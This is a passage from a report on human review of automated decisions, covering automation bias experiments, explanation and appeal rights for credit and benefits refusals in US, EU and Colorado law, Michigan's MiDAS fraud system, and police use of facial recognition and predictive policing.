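Planted errors may also make reviewers look better than they are. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. A reviewer who sees a planted error every morning may therefore be more alert than one who sees a real error every few weeks. That is a good reason to keep planting errors, but the bank shouldn't assume that reviewers would do as well without them. The Dutch authority adds that poorly managed monitoring can make staff less willing to question the software.

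The most direct test is to send a random half of the cases through without review and compare the results. A lender can then judge decisions by actual repayments instead of experts' opinions, at least for the loans it makes. But small differences take many cases to detect. An organisation would need about 12,500 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 5% to 5.8% at the usual 5% significance level. If the law requires a human decision, the organisation can't remove the review, but it can compare two versions of it.

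### Judging before seeing the score

Reviewers might think more independently if they had to decide before seeing the software's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this design with 199 participants, along with two similar ones that made people wait for the advice or click to request it. Participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the software showed its advice with an explanation. They still followed wrong advice fairly often, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

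Reviewers who form their own judgment first aren't necessarily more accurate. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues ran a similar test in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the software's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They took no longer than the others.

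Regulators place different emphasis on when a person should step in. Shoosmiths quotes the ICO's view that human involvement should usually come after the automated decision and relate to the actual outcome. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers review less meaningful if the person only checks a finished output. A bank could satisfy both regulators by having the underwriter write down a provisional decision, then look at the score and make the final decision. The bank could then record how often underwriters changed their decisions after seeing the score, and check whether those changes were improvements.

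### Reasons and explanations

Having to justify a decision can make people more careful. In a 2000 study using a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that participants made fewer automation-related errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

The EDPS suggests that reviewers might have to explain why they rejected an output. If they don't also have to explain why they accepted one, agreeing becomes the easy option, much as it was for the Polish advisers. The Dutch authority takes the better approach and says reviewers should be able to justify either decision. Even a short note such as "checked the payslips, income is correct" shows that the reviewer looked at more than the score.

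Explanations from the software have had mixed results. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, which the EDPS describes, wrong recommendations did the most harm when they came with simple, limited explanations. Gagan Bansal and colleagues, also in 2021, found that explanations made people more likely to accept the software's advice, whether it was right or wrong. But Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can reduce overreliance if they make the answer much easier to check.

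That probably accounts for much of the difference. "Refused because of poor credit history" sounds convincing but gives a loan officer nothing to check. "Refused because of missed payments on a store card in March" lets the officer ask whether the applicant ever had that card.

The rest of the screen can influence reviewers too. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that a red risk score may imply guilt before the reviewer has read anything. It also suggests mixing randomly chosen people into the flagged cases, so that a fraud investigator can't assume every file is suspicious.

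### Adding a second reviewer

The EDPS recommends considering a second reviewer for critical decisions. This person would either check the first reviewer's decision or judge the case separately. The effect of adding a second reviewer depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose two reviewers are each as good as the one in the benefits example and make their mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes introduced | Errors left |
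|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 28 | 58 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 32 | 55 | 73 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 8 | 1 | 43 |

Letting either reviewer override the software corrects the most software mistakes but leaves the most errors overall. Requiring both to agree on an override leaves fewer errors than the software alone, although 42 of the original 50 mistakes remain. An agency might still let either reviewer cancel a benefit termination, for example, if it considers a wrongful termination much worse than an overpayment.

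Real reviewers are unlikely to be independent, because they see the same file and the same score. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated instructions. The evidence for the "four eyes" principle is weaker than its popularity suggests. The EDPS cites a laboratory study by Jan Schikora in support of it, but that study examined bribery and found that requiring two people to decide together increased corruption.

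### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raised a more basic objection to relying on reviewers. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. The EDPS notes that investigators also criticised Uber for not doing enough to make sure its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

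The same could happen to a benefits officer who has 60 files a day to review and approves a wrongful termination of benefits. The agency can truthfully say that an officer made the final decision. A law that requires human review may make this easier, because it guarantees that there is someone to blame.

One reply is that reviewers sometimes deserve blame. The safety driver had one main task and wasn't doing it. Skitka's accountability experiments suggest that reviewers would have less reason to be careful if nobody ever held them responsible.

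Another reply is to keep responsibility with the organisation. The EDPS says that after a failure, investigators should ask why the system produced more alerts than the operator could handle, not only why the operator missed one. European privacy law already works partly this way, since the Dutch regulator fined Uber, not its employees, for the drivers' deactivations. But a fine on the company doesn't stop a manager from disciplining the officer. Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, goes further, arguing that institutions should have to justify using an algorithm at all before they rely on human oversight.

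Chiodo and colleagues would link responsibility to how the review is set up, so that the law doesn't scapegoat someone who could only click a button. This seems right, and the tests described above would help to apply it. If tests with planted errors show that careful officers with eight minutes per file catch only 40% of mistakes, one missed mistake is weak evidence that an officer was negligent. The agency that set the eight-minute limit would bear more responsibility, particularly if it had seen the test results.

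## Review after the decision: explanations, appeals and reconsideration

If a bank refuses a woman a loan because her credit file shows someone else's missed payments, she may still get the loan. She first has to learn why she was refused, see the file, get the mistake corrected and persuade someone to reconsider her application. If that fails, she may be able to go to court. Each step depends on the one before, so if the refusal notice is vague or never arrives, she may be unable to take any of the later ones.

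### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, a lender generally must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give its specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. Lenders usually give no more than four reasons, because the official commentary on the regulation says a longer list is unlikely to help.

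The commentary also suggests that the lender can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose the woman had applied to an American bank where more points mean lower risk.

| Factor | Her points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 55 | 35 |
| Time in current job | 25 | 35 | 10 |
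| Income | 30 | 28 | None |

The bank would list payment history first and time in her job second. Ranking the reasons is easy when the points add up. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so the lender has to estimate how much each contributed, and different methods can produce different reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said in 2022 that lenders must give reasons even when their models are complex. It added in 2023 that "purchasing history" would generally be too vague a reason if a lender had cut someone's credit limit because of particular spending habits.

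Because the bank used a credit bureau's file, a second law applies, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The bank must name the bureau, disclose the credit score it used, and tell the woman that she can get a free copy of her file and dispute mistakes. In the file she would find a store card she never had. If she disputed it, the bureau would normally have 30 days to investigate. But neither law requires the bank to reopen her application or have a person review it, so she might have to apply again.

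Mistakes like this are fairly common. In a Federal Trade Commission study published in 2013, 1,001 consumers checked their credit reports. About a quarter found an error that might matter, and corrections moved about 5% of the participants into a better risk category.

### What counts as an explanation in the EU

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case about the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of the company's automated assessment. When the customer asked how the assessment worked, the company's answer suggested that their credit was good, which did little to explain the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had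 not explained enough, but the customer was still trying to enforce that ruling when the case reached the EU court.

The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't use either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer the extent to which different data would have changed the result.

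Our applicant might be told that she scored 23, and that without the missed payments on the store card she would have scored 14 and got the loan. She would then know which entry to dispute and that correcting it would be enough to get the loan. She couldn't learn either of these things from an American notice that lists "payment history".

However, many changes could have led to approval, and the bank can choose which to mention. If it told her only that she would have passed with another £4,000 of income, that might be true, but it wouldn't help her find the mistake. So the bank should also have to disclose which data mattered most.

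Companies often object that explanations would reveal trade secrets. The court said that a company must then give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person can see. Colorado's law leaves the initial decision to the organisation. It can withhold a trade secret as long as it tells the person it has done so, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk information.

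### Asking for a person in Colorado

Colorado's law goes beyond explanations and lets people ask for a human review, although the court order described earlier has put enforcement on hold. Staney gives the deadlines in the rules that the Attorney General adopted in November 2026:

- The organisation has 30 days to send a disclosure after an adverse decision.
- It has 15 days to answer a request for more information.
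- It must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45.

Suppose an employer rejects an applicant on 4 January 2027 and uses all the time available. The disclosure arrives on 3 February and the further information on 18 February. If the applicant asks for a review that day, the employer can take until 4 April, by which time it will almost certainly have filled the job. The delay matters less for a loan, since the bank can still lend the money in April.

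Under the rules, AI "may not assist" in the review. This stops an organisation from using similar software to confirm the first answer. The drawback is that a language model might find a contradictory payslip in a long file faster than a person, and software often predicts better than people in ordinary cases. But people who ask for a review often bring facts that the software never had, and human overrides have worked best in that situation. The ban is therefore easier to defend for reviews than it would be for every application.

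Zweifel-Keegan explains that the right to correct data covers facts, but not opinions, predictions or scores. The woman could use it to have the missed payments removed, but she would need the human review to make the bank change her score.

Employees who review decisions may be reluctant to overrule their boss or admit their own mistake. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the August draft addressed this by requiring, where feasible, a reviewer who was neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. The reviewer also needed suitable training and the authority to change the outcome. The Attorney General revised the rules in October and November, so the adopted wording may differ.

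Organisations have to offer a review only where it is "commercially reasonable". Without further guidance, a company with thousands of refusals could argue that reviewing them would cost too much. Seyfarth reports that the August draft listed factors for judging this and presumed in some cases that a review was reasonable. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes those cases as severe and irreversible denials of basic human needs. Under that approach, an agency that ended someone's housing support would probably have to show why it couldn't review the case, while a bank that refused a car loan probably wouldn't.

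SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, said the August draft's treatment of "commercially reasonable" followed its own earlier advice. Consumers have some reason to worry about a limit that the industry helped shape, although SIFMA still objected to other parts of the draft.

### Objections from both sides

Lenders objected most strongly to the timetable. AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, warned in September that businesses might have two months or less to prepare once the rules were settled. They would need to find and train reviewers, give them access to the original evidence and keep records of their work. The complaint is reasonable because badly prepared reviewers can introduce more errors than they correct. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months and argued that the October draft's rule on human review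 went beyond the statute, which requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision.

The Chamber also didn't want companies to have to disclose scores and rankings, because competitors or fraudsters might use them to work out how a model operates. It preferred that companies disclose the categories of data behind a score. One applicant's score reveals very little about a model, though thousands of scores might reveal more. Without the score, an applicant can't tell whether they missed the cut-off by a little or a lot.

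The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay thought the draft was too weak and argued that some provisions would let companies evade responsibility.

In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, objects that an applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information" doesn't know what to investigate. If the employer says that its records show four months of relevant experience and it wanted twelve, the applicant can check the records or argue that other work should count. Thornhill also asks for protection from avoidable harm while a review is pending, and for records of what the reviewer considered.

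The August draft didn't fully meet this standard. Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) rejected "internal standards or policies" as a reason but accepted "credit score and length of employment". In another example, a landlord charged a double deposit because of a predicted risk of property damage. The draft required the landlord to disclose the tenant's score of 82 out of 100 and the data behind it. That explanation would be much more useful.

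Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that banks will have to show Colorado customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan. The adopted rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), so a borrower whose lender uses software to refuse a repayment plan may also be able to ask for a review.

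### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

California generally lets businesses choose between offering an opt-out before the decision and a human appeal after it. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business that offers the opt-out must explain in advance how it will decide without the technology.

An opt-out protects people who distrust automated decisions in general, without making them wait for a refusal. But it wouldn't help someone who has no reason to expect a mistake. The woman applying for a car loan didn't know that her file contained another person's debts, so she would probably have accepted the automated process. An appeal would help her more, if the business told her enough to find the error. However, the business chooses which of the two to offer, and may well prefer appeals because few people are likely to use them.

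Unlike Colorado, California doesn't limit these rights to what is commercially reasonable, but it has exceptions, including the one for hiring described earlier. Its privacy law also exempts much of the data that banks collect, which means many loan applicants won't benefit.

### Michigan's fraud notices

Appeals can fail completely when people don't receive the first notice. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' records and treated discrepancies as possible fraud.

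Some of the discrepancies came from how MiDAS calculated weekly wages. Employers reported wages for each quarter, and the software could spread them evenly over the 13 weeks, much as Australia's Robodebt scheme later averaged annual income. Suppose a man earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost his job and truthfully claimed benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would calculate that he had earned $500 every week, so he would appear to have hidden $500 a week while claiming benefits.

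The system then sent claimants a questionnaire that asked whether they had intentionally given false information. If they didn't reply within ten days, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud without any employee examining the case. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after they found work. Claimants had 30 days to appeal a finding they might not know about. Some found out only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment, so someone accused of fraudulently collecting $1,000 might owe $5,000 before interest.

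The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015. It first re-examined 22,427 of them and reversed 93%, a figure that people often quote as the system's error rate. After settling a federal lawsuit in early 2017, it completed a wider review and reversed a slightly smaller share of the findings made by software alone.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
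|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some employee involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

About 70% of the fraud findings were wrong. Those that involved an employee were wrong about half as often as those that didn't, but the agency hadn't assigned cases at random, so the employees may have dealt with different kinds of cases. Thousands of people were still wrongly accused in cases that involved an employee. A reversal meant only that the agency no longer considered the case fraud, so some of these claimants may still have been overpaid by mistake.

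Claimants sued the agency in 2015 in *Bauserman*. The agency argued that they were too late because the time limit started when it issued the fraud notices. The Michigan Supreme Court held in 2019 that the limit started when the state took the claimants' money, which protected people who had never seen a notice. In 2022 it ruled 4–3 that the claimants could seek damages for the violation of their constitutional right to due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year, nine years after MiDAS started. A court case can compensate people after a failure on this scale, but it is far too slow for someone who needs this month's benefit to pay the rent.

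### The errors that appeals miss

Even when every notice arrives, most people don't appeal. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims and 800 of the refusals are wrong. If 3% of those 800 people appeal and half of the 24 appeals succeed, the agency corrects 12 errors and leaves 788 uncorrected.

| Share of wrongly refused people who appeal | Share of their appeals that succeed | Errors corrected | Errors left |
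|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 50% | 12 | 788 |
| 3% | 100% | 24 | 776 |
| 30% | 50% | 120 | 680 |

Perfect reviewers would correct only 12 more errors. The agency would correct far more if more people appealed, for instance in response to clearer notices, but it would need staff to handle the additional cases.

Lenders rarely publish comparable figures, but appeal rates vary widely within American health insurance. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide public health cover, mainly to older people. KFF, a health policy organisation, found that these insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7% of these. For plans sold on the federal HealthCare.gov marketplace, people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims that year, and insurers reversed 44%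 of the appealed denials.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 82% success rate can't be applied to all denials. But about 2.8 million of the Medicare Advantage denials were never appealed. If only one in ten of those was wrong, about 280,000 mistakes went uncorrected, almost as many as the roughly 306,000 denials that insurers overturned.

The people who appeal may also differ from those who don't. Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard studied property taxes, which American authorities often base on statistical estimates of home values. In 2022, they found that minority homeowners in the Chicago area were less likely to appeal and less likely to win, and typically got smaller reductions when they won. An appeals process can therefore widen a gap between groups even if every successful appeal corrects a real mistake.

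### Using one appeal to find other errors

An agency can correct more of the 788 remaining errors if it uses successful appeals to find similar mistakes. Suppose its reviewers record why they reversed the 12 decisions, and four involved records that mixed up two people with the same name. The agency could then search all its refusals for files with conflicting birth dates or addresses. If it found another 240 such files and a review showed that 90 of the refusals were wrong, it would correct more than seven times as many errors as the appeals did, without any of those 90 people having to appeal.

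This works only if reviewers record the cause of each error, because the agency can't search for the same error in other cases if the entry reads only "decision reversed". The agency must also reopen the old cases, because correcting the software would help only later claimants. It will still miss the kinds of error that nobody appeals, so it also needs to check a random sample of refusals.

The British government did something similar with Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. Individual appeals led to a dispute over how officials should assess people who can't travel alone because of severe psychological distress. After losing in the High Court, the government announced in January 2018 that it would review about 1.6 million claims, and estimated that up to 220,000 people might receive more money.

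## Police use: from computer alert to stop or arrest

Police can't undo a wrongful stop the way an agency can correct an underpayment, and an officer has only seconds to decide whether to stop someone. The officer has an advantage over a loan underwriter because the person is present and can answer questions or show a passport, but the officer usually has to stop them to get that information.

### From watchlist to stop

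London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) has used live facial recognition since 2016. The High Court's judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes in detail the Met's current policy, which dates from September 2024.

Officers first need a permitted reason to put up the cameras. They can do so in a crime or missing-person hotspot, to protect an event or critical infrastructure, or to find someone whom specific intelligence places at the camera location. A separate authorising officer must agree that the deployment is proportionate.

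Officers then build a watchlist to suit that reason. For a crime hotspot, it can include people wanted by the courts, people whom police suspect of serious crimes or of offences common in the area, and some people under court orders. An error at this stage is hard to catch later. If a court has withdrawn a warrant but the watchlist still includes the person, the software will identify them correctly and officers will stop someone who is no longer wanted.

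As people walk past, the software converts each face into a set of numbers and calculates how similar it is to each face on the list. It produces an alert if the score passes a cut-off, which the Met raised from 0.6 to 0.64 in July 2024. The score measures similarity, so 0.64 doesn't mean a 64% chance that the match is right. With a higher cut-off, there are fewer false alerts but more wanted people go undetected.

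An operator watches the live footage to make sure the system is working and to support the officers on the street. The software blurs every face that hasn't triggered an alert. After an alert, trained "engagement officers" compare the two pictures, consider whether something like poor light could have caused a mistake, and decide whether to approach.

Under the policy, an alert must not automatically lead to an approach, and isn't enough by itself to justify an arrest, search or detention. The officer's role is constitutive, since nothing happens unless an officer acts. But the policy also sets a "general expectation" that officers will engage with the person, which makes approaching the normal response.

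### How many alerts are right

Whether that expectation is sensible depends on how often the alerts are correct. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the Met's software at a cut-off of 0.6. With 10,000 people on the watchlist, the software produced a false alert for about one face in 6,000.

Suppose 100,000 people walk past the cameras, ten of them are on the watchlist, and the software finds seven of the ten. At one false alert per 6,000 faces, it also flags about 17 people who aren't on the list. Only seven of the 24 alerts are right, because almost no one who walks past is on the watchlist. The table shows results for the same crowd at different false alert rates.

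| False alert rate | Source of the rate | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6,000 | Laboratory test, 10,000 on the watchlist | 17 | 30% |
| 1 in 33,435 | Met deployments, January to September 2024 | 3 | 70% |
| 1 in 60,000 | Laboratory test, 1,000 on the watchlist | 2 | 81% |
| About 1 in 250,000 | Met deployments in a recent year | 0.4 | 95% |

The last rate comes from the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, which gives 12 false alerts from more than three million faces.

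The Met's real alerts have been correct even more often than those in the table. Holgate and Farbey report that only 2.1% were false between January and early September 2024. With one false alert per 33,435 faces, that works out to roughly one alert for every 700 people, or about 140 correct alerts per 100,000 faces instead of seven. The police had chosen places where they expected to find people on their lists, so they were not scanning a random crowd.

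Results can be very different elsewhere. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras during a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, and police made 173 arrests. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces and got one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

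A correct match also doesn't mean that the person has done anything wrong that day. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes how police used the technology at this year's Notting Hill Carnival to stop 86 registered sex offenders. They arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The software had also matched the other 79 correctly, but police did not arrest them for a breach.

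Police also don't know how many wanted people walk past without an alert, so the published figures can't show how many suspects the police have missed because of the higher cut-off.

The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged between September 2024 and September 2025 were Black. Ten is a small number, but even if 40% of the people passing the cameras had been Black, chance alone would produce eight or more about 1% of the time. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference by race in its test. Both findings could be true if the watchlists contained a high proportion of Black people, because a Black passer-by would have more chances to resemble someone on the list.

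### What the officers' check adds

Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Met's early trials and published their findings in July 2019. They could assess 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22, and identity checks showed that 14 of those matches were wrong.

Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to treat an alert as a reason to stop someone. Officers on the street sometimes moved before their colleagues had finished comparing the pictures. The software has improved greatly since then, but the Met's written policy contains a similar presumption, in the form of a "general expectation". That is easier to defend when 98% of alerts are right than when most are wrong, as they were in the trials Fussey and Murray studied.

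The check is also hard because the software flags only people who look like someone on the list. In 2015, David White and colleagues tested people on lists of similar faces produced by passport software. Passport officers made mistakes about half the time, no better than students, even though they used such software every day. Specialist facial examiners did considerably better, so training can help.

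Officers may continue a stop even when they suspect the match is wrong. In February 2024, before the current policy, cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people, to his brother. Officers doubted that he was the man on the watchlist, but they still questioned him, told him to prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He eventually showed them a picture of his passport on his phone.

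More recent figures roughly indicate how much officers' judgement helps. Of the 12 false alerts between January and early October 2025, four led to no contact with the person. If officers rejected all four after looking at the pictures, they caught a third of the software's mistakes. They caught fewer if some of the four people got away before officers could stop them.

### Face searches and wrongful arrests

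American police, by contrast, mostly use facial recognition to search millions of driving licence photos or mugshots for faces similar to one in a security camera picture. The detective has days rather than seconds to check the result, yet the known mistakes have had much more serious consequences than a stop in the street.

One reason is the size of the database. In the British laboratory test, a watchlist ten times as long produced ten times as many false alerts. If that pattern held, searching 30 million photos would produce, on average, one false match for every two searches, even with good pictures. Many search tools also list the most similar faces whether or not the culprit is in the database, so the detective always has somebody to investigate.

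Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters in January 2020, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. They held him for about 30 hours. The New York Times later reported that the facial recognition search had returned 243 photos and that Williams's old licence photo was ninth on the list. An analyst picked it as the best match. Detectives then put his picture in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who chose him even though she had seen only the video of the theft.

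The line-up wasn't separate evidence, because the software had searched for a face resembling the one in the video, and a witness comparing the line-up with the video was likely to choose the same face. Detroit police made a similar mistake in 2023, when they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. The victim had picked her from a line-up after a face search.

Williams settled his lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000 and a new procedure, which a court can enforce for four years. Detroit police:

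- can't arrest someone based only on a face search, or on a line-up that directly follows one,
- can't put someone in a line-up because of a face search unless independent and reliable evidence links the person to the crime,
- must train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour,
- must audit every case since 2017 in which they used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant.

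The second rule is the most useful, because many forces already had a policy that a match was only a lead. That policy does little if a detective can turn the lead into evidence by showing the same photo to a witness. Under the Detroit rule, the detective first needs other evidence, such as phone records that place the suspect near the shop.

Other forces have often ignored their own weaker rules. In January 2025, The Washington Post examined 23 police departments that kept and released detailed records. It found that 15 had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own policy. The finding doesn't give a national rate, because the newspaper couldn't study departments without such records.

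Wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition have continued. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen in recent years, counting only cases that have become public. In July 2025, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested a 50-year-old grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting. She spent six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

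Courts are starting to treat the failure to corroborate a face recognition match as a possible constitutional violation. Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested in Kentucky in 2024 for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit and denied the detective immunity at this stage. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that police can't make an arrest on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective's department allegedly had a policy that treated matches only as leads, but the court hasn't yet decided what he did. The risk of personal liability gives detectives a reason to look for other evidence, which an internal policy may not do.

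A lawsuit in Reno, Nevada, concerns whether the city is also responsible for an arrest that followed a mistaken facial recognition match. A casino's system identified Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned. He showed identification in his own name, but a police officer arrested him anyway, and only his fingerprints settled who he was. Burt (2026) reports in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* that the city's liability may depend on how it trained its officers. Killinger's identification was better evidence than the casino's match, and an officer who has learned how often such systems confuse similar faces would be more likely to believe it.

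### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, bars anyone from acting or making a decision based on a remote biometric identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Remote biometric identification means identifying people from a distance by comparing them with a database, so the rule doesn't cover a passport gate that only checks whether a traveller matches their own passport.

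In the example with 24 alerts, suppose that each reviewer confirms all seven correct matches and rejects half of the 17 false ones. With one reviewer, about eight or nine false alerts remain. With two reviewers who judge independently, about four remain, so officers would approach the right person about seven times out of 11. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, the second check removes no more false alerts.

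The Act requires separate checks by two people, but under its preamble one of them can be the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system to log both checks automatically. An operator in a van and an officer on the street could probably comply within a few seconds. The log would show that both had pressed "confirm", but not whether the officer had looked at the pictures before hearing the operator's opinion.

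The requirement for two people doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a wrong identification can lead to arrest or deportation. A government could argue that a second check takes too long when a suspect is walking away, but that argument is weak when a detective is searching old footage. The July 2026 amendment also delayed the requirement until December 2027.

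Since February 2025, EU law has also limited police use of live facial recognition in public to a short list of serious purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. A national law must allow it, and a judge or independent authority must normally authorise each use beforehand. Prior authorisation moves the decision to use the technology from the officer on the street to someone with more time.

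### British law

Britain has no equivalent statute, so the rules come mainly from general laws and the police's own policies. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that the Met's policy left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The High Court rejected their challenge in April 2026. It distinguished the Met's policy from the South Wales policy that the Court of Appeal had found too vague in *Bridges* in 2020.

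The Met won, but Thompson and Carlo didn't argue that the policy was disproportionate, and they had already settled Thompson's claim about his own stop. Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. The court didn't decide, for example, whether officers check alerts well enough. The claimants planned to appeal, according to Starkey (2026) in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*.

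The government now accepts that the law needs to be clearer. In November 2026 the Home Office announced a new legal framework, with independent testing for bias, a binding code of practice and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using facial recognition. The framework would be part of the Police Reform Bill, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

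Under the plans, police could use facial recognition only when they believe that wanted people "could be present" in an area. Wanted people could be present almost anywhere in central London, so this would exclude very little of it. The code of practice, which the government hasn't written yet, may matter more because it could set standards for how officers check a match, such as how long they have and whether they must record why they accepted it.

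A hundred Met officers are trying out handheld facial recognition, which Big Brother Watch (2026) opposes because it lets police scan people's faces without their consent. With a fixed camera, the software picks someone out and an officer checks its choice, whereas with a handheld device the officer picks someone and the software tries to identify them. Handheld devices could shorten some stops, since an officer could quickly find out that a person isn't on a list. But checking the match afterwards doesn't correct a bad reason for choosing that person, and false alert rates from fixed cameras don't measure whom officers choose to scan.

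### Predicting crime by person and by place

Some police software is designed to predict who will commit crimes rather than to find people who are already wanted. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. For example, police can't use software that labels a man a likely burglar based only on his age, address and debts.

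The ban doesn't cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. If a witness saw the man leaving the burgled house, police could use software to help assess his involvement. This rule is stricter than requiring a human reviewer, because an officer who approved the first prediction would still have no facts about a crime. But when police combine a profile with weak evidence, the word "solely" leaves room for argument, as it does in Article 22 of the GDPR.

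Predictions about places generally fall outside the ban. The Met uses a simple version to find crime hotspots. It divides London into hexagons 400 metres across and scores each one on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days they happened on, with an adjustment for neighbouring hexagons. Software like this doesn't select anyone for a stop, so the main point for review is when a supervisor plans patrols and decides where to send officers or cameras.

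Software can make better patrol plans than people. In a Los Angeles experiment published in 2015, George Mohler and colleagues compared a computer model with police crime analysts. The model correctly predicted about 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. Crime fell by an average of 7.4% when patrols followed the model's predictions, while patrols based on the analysts' maps had no significant effect. Some of the researchers had founded PredPol, a company that sold such software.

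Results in ordinary use can be much worse. The Markup, a news organisation, examined 23,631 predictions that PredPol's software made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a crime that was later reported in the predicted category and place. A police captain said that officers had hardly used the predictions, if at all, so patrols probably hadn't prevented the other predicted crimes.

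A supervisor also needs to know where the crime data came from. Residents usually report burglaries themselves, but officers find most of the drug offences they record. If the software sends more patrols to one estate, officers will record more drug offences there, and the software may then send even more patrols. The supervisor can break this cycle by leaving such offences out of the predictions, or by sending some patrols to areas the software hasn't chosen. An officer on the estate can't see the problem, because each drug offence they record is real.

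## Oversight of the whole system: targets, cut-offs and audits

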